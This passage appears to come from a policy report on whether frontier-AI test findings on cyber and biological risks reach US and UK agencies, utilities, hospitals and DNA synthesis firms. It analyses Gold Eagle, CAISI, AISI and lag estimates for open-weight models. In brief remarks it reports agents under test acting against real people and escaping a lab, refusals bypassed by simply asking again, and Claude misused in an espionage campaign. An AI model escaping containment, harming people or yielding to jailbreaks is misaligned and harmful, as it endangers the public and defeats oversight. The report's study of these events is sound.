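A water utility can use that advice, but it's weak evidence that test results reached CISA. The notice refers to AI's general effect on the time between a patch and an attack, and doesn't mention any model tests. CISA also issued the directive eight days after the order, so it had presumably started drafting it before the order.

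There is less to report on tools for small operators. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. That was the company's own announcement, and it doesn't show that CISA had secured access for any rural hospital.

The White House finished the early-access scheme in August but still hadn't released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the scheme covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI may have lost early access to some American models because of such a restriction.

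It is equally unclear who the trusted partners are. The government withheld their names in the Protect Democracy lawsuit, but the dates of its records show that officials began approving partners five weeks before the framework's date.

Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that the government could use its say against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports his warning and supports it by noting that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. The same problem could affect a hospital group or a utility, which couldn't tell if it was left out because officials judged it unsuitable, disliked it or never considered it.

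The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the administration's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025, might have suited operators better. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, and it would share information about AI security threats across the infrastructure sectors. Unlike the clearinghouse, it could in principle handle all four kinds of finding, and CAISI would be involved from the start. Executive Order 14409, signed eleven months later, doesn't mention the center. The department doesn't need an order to set one up, so it may not have dropped the idea, but the center's status is unclear.

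Trump created another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. According to his announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with "Critical Infrastructure Providers", among many others. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, none of whom runs CISA. The quoted passages don't mention test results.

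### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse is the order's most visible result. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Operators and open-source software groups take part, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the government hadn't named them. The article said Anthropic was expected to join.

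Gold Eagle works with an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Accounts differ on where one ends and the other begins, but a flaw appears to travel roughly like this:

1. Someone who has found a flaw reports it, anonymously if they like. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone may do so.
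2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. If the report meets CISA's rules for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).
4. Coordinators work with the vendor, which writes a patch.
5. VINCE publishes the flaw and the recommended fix.

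CAISI could use this route today for any flaw that a model finds during a test. Whether it has ever done so isn't public.

Operators such as water companies learn about the flaw only at step 5, at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. In July a senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle's administrators were building a system to share information about flaws with the people who needed it, without leaks. Such a system could warn a water company before publication, so it could disconnect the product while the vendor was still working on a patch. The White House's announcement also promised "prioritized and actionable" information for defenders in government and the private sector, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). No operator seems to have confirmed receiving any.

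National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) inferred that financial institutions would come first, based on the Treasury's statements. That order makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and the Treasury already knows them. But banks have far more security staff than waterworks do, so help may go first to the sector that needs it least.

The government presented Gold Eagle as a new way for industry and government to work together quickly. Cairncross told a security conference in August that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He preferred a flexible network through which companies and agencies could share information and respond to events. The risk of obsolescence is a fair argument against detailed technical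 rules, but a weaker one against a simple duty to pass on warnings, because that duty wouldn't become outdated when the next model came out.

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found outside experts divided. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which secures AI coding software, thought the private sector was already doing the job. By then IBM, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard, a software security firm, had each started or joined a similar project. Stamos also said that Congress had given CISA the task of raising awareness, before the administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships with operators. He wanted the government to rebuild those partnerships. If he's right about the freeze, CISA could receive every CAISI finding and still struggle to reach operators.

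Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw more value in it. She said that if Gold Eagle confirmed flaws, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, it would turn noise into something defenders could use. But she doubted that it had enough staff. The coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, which receives the reports, had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, and that the Treasury had neither the experience nor the trust that CISA had built.

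A report that waits a month in a queue would not help defenders catch up with attackers, who are already ahead. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches came an average of seven days after working attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought the government could be most useful by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that small operators, such as local governments, had the most to gain because they can't find or assess new flaws on their own. Both were describing what Gold Eagle might do for operators.

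Companies also have to be willing to report. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that they might hesitate to disclose a flaw that has no fix yet, because it wasn't clear how the law would protect them. Much of the protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share threat information. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The senior White House official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In an alert titled *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein suggested that contract terms might replace some of that protection if the act lapsed.

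Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because without one, nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. The government doesn't seem to have published a baseline or a count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix. The British government did publish the number of findings from its much smaller code pilot.

### CAISI's money, leadership and influence

CAISI's small budget and staff leave it poorly placed to push its findings through any of these channels. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million a year from Congress and half of a $10 million two-year loan. Including the loan explains why Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times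 as many staff. The House bill to put CAISI into law would raise its funding to $20 million.

The budget limits sharing as well as testing. A small team with a queue of unreleased models to test will probably make rewriting the results for utilities its lowest priority.

CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026, a decision Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An acting director with another full-time job has less time than a permanent one to agree with CISA's director on which findings CISA gets and when, and less authority to make that agreement last.

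In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took them offline for some weeks. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of them days earlier. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and advisers including Bessent, Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, so the details are uncertain. If the account is broadly right, CAISI's results had little influence even on officials in its own department, who could have obtained them more easily than CISA or the utilities could.

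CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which could make this better or worse. Some people told the Associated Press that the change might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also speed up sharing, since a White House official can call the NSA and CISA into the same meeting. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. A muted finding could be worse for a utility than none, because the utility might conclude that it didn't need to prepare.

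The Associated Press didn't name the office. If it is Cairncross's, as earlier reporting about his role at CAISI might suggest, its power to help is limited. Frazier says that office has 85 people and few powers of its own, and relies on the president's confidence to get other agencies to act. It can ask CISA to warn hospitals but can't order it to.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, raised a different objection, telling the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief in charge of the new force framed model safety as a matter of executive discretion and secrecy. An intelligence chief may well take the cyber results more seriously than a commerce secretary would, but his staff are used to restricting information to people with clearance.

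### The route as it stands

The table below shows the links a finding would pass through from the test to the operator. "Ordered" means that Executive Order 14409 provides for the link, but there is no public confirmation that anything has passed through it.

| From | To | What would pass | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NSA | Results of joint tests | Membership documented; no specific result on record | TRAINS |
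| CAISI | CISA | Results of joint tests | Membership documented; no specific result on record | TRAINS |
| NSA | CISA's director | Whether a model passes the threshold | Ordered | Section 3(a) |
| NSA and partner agencies | AI developers and researchers | Assessments of models | Ordered, "as appropriate" | Section 3(a) |
| AI developers | Trusted partners | Early access to a model | Approvals documented; names withheld | The government's index of records |
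| CAISI | Gold Eagle | Software flaws | Unknown | Open to anyone who reports a flaw |
| Gold Eagle | Operators | Flaws and fixes | Ordered | Section 2(d); distribution system under construction in July |
| CISA | Operators | Security tools, possibly models | Ordered | Section 2(c) |
| AI-ISAC | Operators | Threat information | Unknown | AI Action Plan |
| CAISI, NSA or CISA | Operators | What a tested model can do | Unknown | No clause provides for it |

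Hospitals and utilities would care most about the last row, which may also be the easiest to fill. CISA already publishes advice for operators, and its director has a formal role in the NSA's decisions about models. After each decision, CISA could issue a short notice telling operators what to disconnect or patch first, without naming the model or giving its classified score. This would not require a new law or body, though the NSA would need to clear the wording. Until CISA does this, American operators such as water companies can read the assessment AISI published in Britain of what GPT-6 Astra can do to a network.

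## Do biological findings reach health agencies and DNA synthesis companies?

Scientists from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Britain's defence science agencies work with the testing institutes, so some biological findings probably reach those agencies. There seems to be no public record of a finding reaching the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a company that makes DNA to order. Those companies may be able to act on a warning sooner than anyone else, because they decide whether to fill a suspicious order.

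### What AISI has measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its broadest biological and chemical results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It didn't name the models, and it withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

One test measured knowledge of biology and chemistry, with more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. Human experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% of the marks. Models' chemistry results were behind their biology results but catching up quickly.

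AISI also asked models to solve problems that come up during experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology problems, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. AI systems marked the answers, and AISI said it was still working out how to check their marking. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs. The ability to interpret photographs could matter more for beginners, who may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

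Another study tested whether people without a scientific background could write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. People with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20 in 100 people had succeeded with only the internet, for example, about 54 in 100 would have succeeded with the model.

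AISI reported that novices could also carry out difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no success rates in the main text. The link between use and success may partly reflect effort, since keen novices probably ask more questions and also work more carefully.

Active Site's randomised trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, found a weaker effect. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, completing all the core tasks, though the results leaned in the models' favour.

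Both findings could be right, because writing good instructions is easier than following them by hand. When judging what novices could do with those models, a health agency should probably give the trial more weight, since random assignment makes it unlikely that participants' keenness explains the result. But developers have since released stronger models. DSIT also cautioned that AISI's results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

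AISI's finding that safeguards had become harder to bypass also comes from tests of biological misuse, on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known method to bypass the first model's safeguards, and more than seven hours and a new method for the second's. This could give a health agency some reassurance about the second model only, because AISI found that some other recent models could be bypassed with basic attacks.

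CAISI has tested biological capabilities too, but it seems to have published nothing comparable.

### Who could use the results?

| Recipient | What it could do with a finding | Public link to AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| UKHSA | Update outbreak plans and the threat estimates behind them | None in the government's factsheet on AISI's report |
| British defence laboratories | Judge whether a model's advice would work in practice | "Defence science agencies" work with AISI |
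| NIH | Steer research money towards vaccines and treatments | Founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce |
| CDC | Watch for unusual infections; tighten checks on laboratories that hold dangerous agents | Not named as a founding member |
| Other parts of the US health department | Stock medicines; advise DNA companies | Only through NIH |
| DNA synthesis companies | Check orders and customers more strictly | None on record |

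According to the UK government's factsheet, AISI's findings feed into AISI's regular work with "national security partners". The defence science agencies the factsheet mentions probably include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose staff at Porton Down study chemical and biological weapons. The factsheet doesn't name that laboratory or UKHSA, but it lists only a few examples, so the omission is weak evidence that UKHSA doesn't see the results.

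AISI's findings could also reach DNA companies through its parent department, DSIT, which published Britain's voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2024. A finding could influence a later edition without being shared outside the department.

In the US, NIH is the only health department agency among the TRAINS Taskforce's founding members. An NIH virologist who helped with a test would have no particular reason to call CDC's outbreak teams or the officials who manage emergency medicines. CDC may have joined since, but NIST hasn't published a current member list.

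Even biologists who work for a taskforce member may not see the results. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined the taskforce, it named two representatives: a psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy and the head of the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). They could ask the laboratory's biologists for help, but the announcement doesn't show whether they did.

The clearinghouse and early-access scheme in Executive Order 14409 concern cyber risks, so they don't help biological findings reach these organizations. A separate policy on high-risk biological research, released in July 2026, might help. Under it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) will convene agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). CAISI's results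 would be an obvious topic for that group, but the passage Nextgov quotes doesn't mention them or name the group's members.

The administration's AI Action Plan also called for a way for DNA synthesis companies to share data so they can spot customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, OSTP leads that task, not CAISI. The shared data would be about customers, so the companies would still need another source of information about what AI models can do.

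### The new rules for DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA online, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and these machines only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

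NIST has to write the screening standards and keep the list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them. CAISI is part of NIST, so this is probably the shortest route in either country from an AI test to a DNA company. If CAISI found that models could disguise a dangerous sequence, NIST could add similar sequences to the tests that screening software must pass. Suppliers would then have to use better software, and NIST wouldn't have to tell them which model had prompted the change.

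It isn't clear whether anything like this has happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the new policy takes account of AI's effect on biology, but doesn't mention a test by either institute. The paper is a short briefing for Congress, so CAISI may have contributed without being mentioned.

The health department's emergency-preparedness office (ASPR) has its own guidance for DNA companies. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* recommends that providers verify who will receive sequences of concern and keep records of transfers. The guidance dates from October 2023, the month before AISI began testing models, so no AISI result could have shaped the original text.

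The new policy leaves large gaps because it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but warned that NIST had much to do in a short time without assured funding, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an account of a report in Science. Foreign suppliers may still follow the rules to keep their American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this kind of commercial pressure to spread screening abroad more than diplomacy would. A CAISI finding that changed NIST's standard could therefore affect a British company.

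The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. A developer that discovers its model can redesign dangerous sequences may therefore have no duty under the policy to tell a DNA company. Some developers publish related information. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got round its biological safeguards, though it didn't claim they meant harm.

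The institutes' published results also come mostly from general-purpose models. DNA companies may learn more from tests of biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for designing molecules. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test these tools through the TRAINS Taskforce, and predicts that list-based screening will increasingly miss AI-generated agents. If tests showed such misses, a screening company would learn that its software needs work, which it can't learn from a model's score on biology questions.

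### How a biological warning differs from a cyber warning

A hospital that learns about a flaw in its software can install a patch or disconnect the machine, but it can't do anything comparable about a pathogen that nobody has identified. A finding that novices are getting better at laboratory work doesn't give vaccine developers a pathogen to target. Even when developers knew which virus they were fighting, the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in late 2020, which was exceptionally fast.

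Agencies can still prepare in ways that would help against many diseases. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued for more spending on vaccine research and hospital readiness because both would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. But UKHSA and CDC would want both anyway, so an AI test result mostly gives them a better argument for the money.

Biological findings also have to stay secret for longer than software flaws. A cyber agency can keep a flaw confidential for a few weeks and then publish it, because the flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but a method for making a dangerous biological agent may work for decades. If an institute warned a hundred companies that models could now help with a particular step for a particular pathogen, attackers could learn from a leak where to concentrate their efforts and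 which tool to use.

A list of suppliers with poor screening would be just as useful to attackers. Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, has a goal for 2030 that policies and disclosures preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that an attacker can't easily tell which provider might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). NIST could preserve this ambiguity by giving each supplier its own test results and publishing only totals.

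DNA synthesis companies may not be allowed to receive the details they need when a test result is classified. They are commercial laboratories, and probably few of their staff hold security clearances. Defence scientists can receive classified results, but they don't process DNA orders.

Officials also get less feedback on whether a biological warning was right. Companies suffer cyber-attacks every day, so an agency can see within months whether attackers are using a new technique. Deliberate biological attacks are very rare. If officials warn of one and nothing happens, they can't easily tell whether the warning worked or there was never a threat, and a finance ministry may assume the second.

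One advantage is that far fewer companies make DNA to order than run waterworks, so a government could brief the main suppliers in a morning.

### What could a screening company do with one sentence?

Suppose an official tells a DNA company only that AI models now help novices with one stage of laboratory work that used to require training. The official doesn't name the model, the stage or any pathogen.

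The company already compares orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, as an executive at one such company describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack). The official's sentence gives the company no new sequences to look for, so the database check doesn't change.

The warning can change how companies check customers. Suppose a two-person start-up with no laboratory record orders something mildly concerning. A reviewer might once have approved the order, partly because the customer didn't seem capable of misusing it. After the warning, she should no longer find inexperience reassuring. She could ask for a reference from a recognised institution and have a second reviewer look at the order.

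The company could also have a person review more borderline orders. If its reviewers now examine 100 orders a month at two hours each, doubling that number would add 200 hours of work a month, more than one full-time job. Customers would wait longer, and some would go elsewhere. Gammack says that providers who skip screening can already win orders from those who don't, so the company would want its competitors to receive the same warning. A NIST standard would therefore be fairer than a private telephone call, although it would take longer to prepare.

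Better records would help if a dangerous order got through. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a June 2026 open letter, argues that such records would let investigators trace a threat to its source even when no single order had looked suspicious. The company could start keeping complete records before the federal rules require it.

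It could have done all of this without the telephone call, because AISI had published much the same finding in a December 2025 report. A private warning would add something if it were more recent, or if it persuaded managers who had ignored the report.

The official could make the sentence more useful by adding whether the stage comes before or after the DNA arrives, which would tell an attacker very little. The company should spend its money on better screening software if models are helping people design sequences, or hire more people to check customers if models are helping people use the DNA once they have it.

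## Do warnings arrive early enough, and does anyone act on them?

Britain's December warning about GPT-6 Astra came one to four months before a comparable model was expected to be available for download, according to the best public estimate. In that time, a hospital could disconnect an old server but probably not replace it. There seems to be no public evidence of how hospitals or other operators responded to the warning.

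A simple sum gives the time a defender has left:

time left = L − d − a

Here L is the open-weight lag, d is the delay between the closed model's release and the warning, and a is the time the defender needs to act. Suppose the lag is six months, the warning comes one month after release, and a water company needs three months to move its pumps to a separate network. The company finishes two months before the open model appears (6 − 1 − 3 = 2). A negative result would mean that the open model appears before the company finishes.

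### How far behind are open models?

AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag most directly. AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then matched each open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

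GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran both open models on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

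The lag may be longer than the seven-month figure. On the range "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber skills, suggesting that DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind. AISI gave the range results less weight because it had far fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall on a range through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking. But only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they provide limited evidence about the hardest work. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the results suggest.

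Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. A weaker model could therefore be dangerous before it matched the most capable ones, at least against a network where nobody notices the failed attempts. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

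Other estimates are similar. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A separate analysis, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, estimated that an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind. Aspen Digital reported that XBOW, which uses AI to test clients' defences, thought GLM-5.2 would have been "the next Mythos" if it had come out half a year earlier. The NCSC's figure of four to six months adds little to these estimates because the agency took it from AISI.

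All these figures describe models that had already been released. AISI warned that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), those two models succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest short-form tasks, so AISI couldn't measure how far above the old trend they were. If GPT-6 Astra is one doubling ahead of that trend, and open-weight developers keep to the old pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, they would need 4.7 months more than usual to catch up, and the lag would grow to roughly nine to twelve months. But the lag has also shrunk within a year. If it shrank again, to three months, an open equivalent of Astra would have been due on 3 December, two days after the warning.

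Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, one should match it between early August and early November. Kimi K3, whose weights were due in late July, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with three in ten for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested and six in ten for the newer one. The British and American institutes judged Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 fully once the weights were out, but its list of posts up to 26 October includes no such result and no report of an open model matching Mythos Preview. This is slight evidence that open developers take longer to match a large jump in capability.

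### How much time did each warning leave?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI's Zero Energy results and the NCSC's advice followed 89 days later, on 1 December. An open equivalent would arrive on 3 January 2027 if it lagged Astra by four months, or on 3 April if it lagged by seven, which is 33 or 123 days after the warning. With a lag of six months, the NCSC's upper figure, it would arrive 92 days after the warning.

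The table gives the same calculation for other public warnings about powerful models. It assumes that defenders act instantly, so they would have to subtract the time they need to act.

| Warning (2026) | Date | Days after release | Days left with a 4-month lag | Days left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: AISI's evaluation | 13 April | 6 | 116 | 208 |
| GPT-5.5: AISI's results in the system card | 23 April | 0 | 122 | 214 |
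| GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's notice of a possible "Critical" cyber level | 7 August | −27 | 149 | 239 |
| GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's confirmation of that level | 1 September | −2 | 124 | 214 |
| GPT-6 Astra: AISI's test of attacks on software suppliers | 28 September | 25 | 97 | 187 |
| GPT-6 Astra: Zero Energy and the NCSC's advice | 1 December | 89 | 33 | 123 |

For Mythos Preview, the count starts at Anthropic's announcement, although only a small group had access at first. AISI's findings about network attacks became public within a week of each model's appearance in April, but almost three months after Astra's.

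But attentive defenders knew a good deal about Astra much earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* covered the August notice. OpenAI's *path to astra*, published two days before the release, described the model's cyber skills in some detail. One of OpenAI's criteria for the Critical level is that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's Zero Energy range tested much the same ability. Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a sharp increase in cyber skills on tests that included attacks on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws.

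The December warning added an official British judgement, based on testing in a whole simulated network, and a list of recommended actions. A water company's only IT specialist is more likely to act on that than on an AI developer's account of its own product. Some operators will also have discounted the earlier warnings because OpenAI has a commercial interest in how powerful its models appear.

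### Why did it take 89 days?

The time needed to run the tests explains little of the delay. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so even a dozen consecutive runs would have taken about three weeks.

AISI's Zero Energy range may not have been ready when Astra came out. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, and the model solved it "the first time we used it", according to AISI's post as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If work began soon after the Mythos Preview test in April, AISI would have finished the range in about September.

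AISI also had to fix its own security after the July incident, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. So it probably held back its riskiest cyber tests from August until October, though its list of posts gives no dates for a pause. It didn't stop testing altogether, since it published results on Astra on 28 September.

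If a pause was the main cause, AISI could have given the same warning around 1 October without it, leaving 94 to 184 days. The pause would still be hard to criticise, because testing the most capable hacking model yet in a laboratory that had just let agents out could have harmed the people AISI was trying to protect.

The same results covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The delay was only 14 days. This doesn't help defenders much, because open-weight developers only need to match the older Astra, which had also solved the range in every completed run. But AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If it had its main results by the release date, a private warning that day would have given operators 47 days instead of 33 on the shorter lag.

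### Attackers who don't wait

The sum doesn't apply to attackers who misuse a closed model, because they don't need to wait for an open one. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers broke a complex operation into small steps and used Claude to automate 80–90% of it, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Mathur reported that AISI pointed out in December that safeguards and monitoring still make it harder to use a closed model's tested abilities in a real attack. If attackers can get past those protections, defenders' time to prepare starts running out on the day the model is released, or earlier if someone steals it.

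Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, by contrast saw the main danger in freely available models. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with them and argued that open models had caught up with closed ones. AISI's July figures suggest that he overstated open models' progress, because the best were still at least four months behind. That lag is long enough to make restrictions on closed models worthwhile, provided that defenders use the time.

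### How long does it take to act?

The NCSC wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. The best official British figures on actual repair times are still those for the government's monitoring service, which takes eight days, down from 50. Cyber Essentials, the certificate that ministers recommended to companies in April, allows 14 days for critical updates.

The next table subtracts these times from the 33 and 123 days that remained on 1 December. The project in the last row is invented but fairly ordinary.

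| Action | Time needed | Days left with a 4-month lag | Days left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a weakness at the government's current speed | 8 days | 25 | 115 |
| Install a critical update at the Cyber Essentials limit | 14 days | 19 | 109 |
| Fix a weakness at the government's former speed | 50 days | −17 | 73 |
| Move a hospital's scanners to a separate network | 180 days | −147 | −57 |

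An organisation that still takes 50 days therefore finishes in time only if the lag is towards the longer end. The scanner project finishes late whether the lag is four months or seven. If the hospital had been warned on the day of Astra's release, it would have finished 32 days early with a seven-month lag but 58 days late with a four-month lag. Earlier warnings help most with jobs that take weeks. The hospital has to start a six-month job before anyone has tested the model in question.

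Government departments may also fix weaknesses faster than a small water company would, because they have a central service that finds weaknesses and chases repairs, and the company doesn't. The averages also don't show the slowest cases, which matter because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

Clearing today's backlog wouldn't be enough either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer internal version of the test. If the result is even roughly right, each security update puts anyone who installs it late at risk, because the update helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Once an open model has that skill, a hospital that takes 14 days to install each update will be exposed again every month. The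 hospital has to use the weeks before then to get faster at updating and to disconnect from the internet any systems it can't update quickly.

AISI had urged this kind of preparation in May, writing of a "critical window to build resilience", as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. An operator that started then had seven more months than one that waited until December, but it had to act based on a general trend, without a finding about Astra.

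### What did AI companies do with the findings?

The fullest evidence on how recipients behave is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from a Harvard research centre that came out in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted the separate findings and then narrowed them down:

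| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 |

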